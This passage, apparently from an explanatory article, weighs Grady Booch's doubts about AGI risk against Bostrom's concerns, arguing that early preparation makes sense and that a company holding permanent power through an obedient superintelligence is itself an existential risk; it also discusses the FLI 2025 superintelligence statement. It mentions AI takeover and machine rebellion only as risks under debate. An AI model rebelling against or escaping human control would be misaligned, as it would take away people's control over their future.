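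This doesn't support the claim about distraction, though. If no government would be ready for the sudden arrival of a superior intelligence, it makes sense to start preparing even if it probably won't come soon, because laws and institutions take years to build. Booch thinks AGI within a generation is unlikely, but he has never called it impossible.

Booch's fear of corporate power is also closer to Bostrom's subject than he seems to think. If one company used an obedient superintelligence to hold power permanently, almost everyone would lose control of their future, even if no machine rebelled. Booch doesn't call this an existential risk, but many people who study the subject would.

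The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would be a better test of Booch's position than the earlier pause letter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures, but whether Booch signed it is unconfirmed. No comment from him on the 2026 calls to slow AI development has surfaced either. He could consistently support the ban while thinking that Bostrom is wrong about takeover, because its requirement of public support matches what he told Marcus about not leaving such decisions to technologists.
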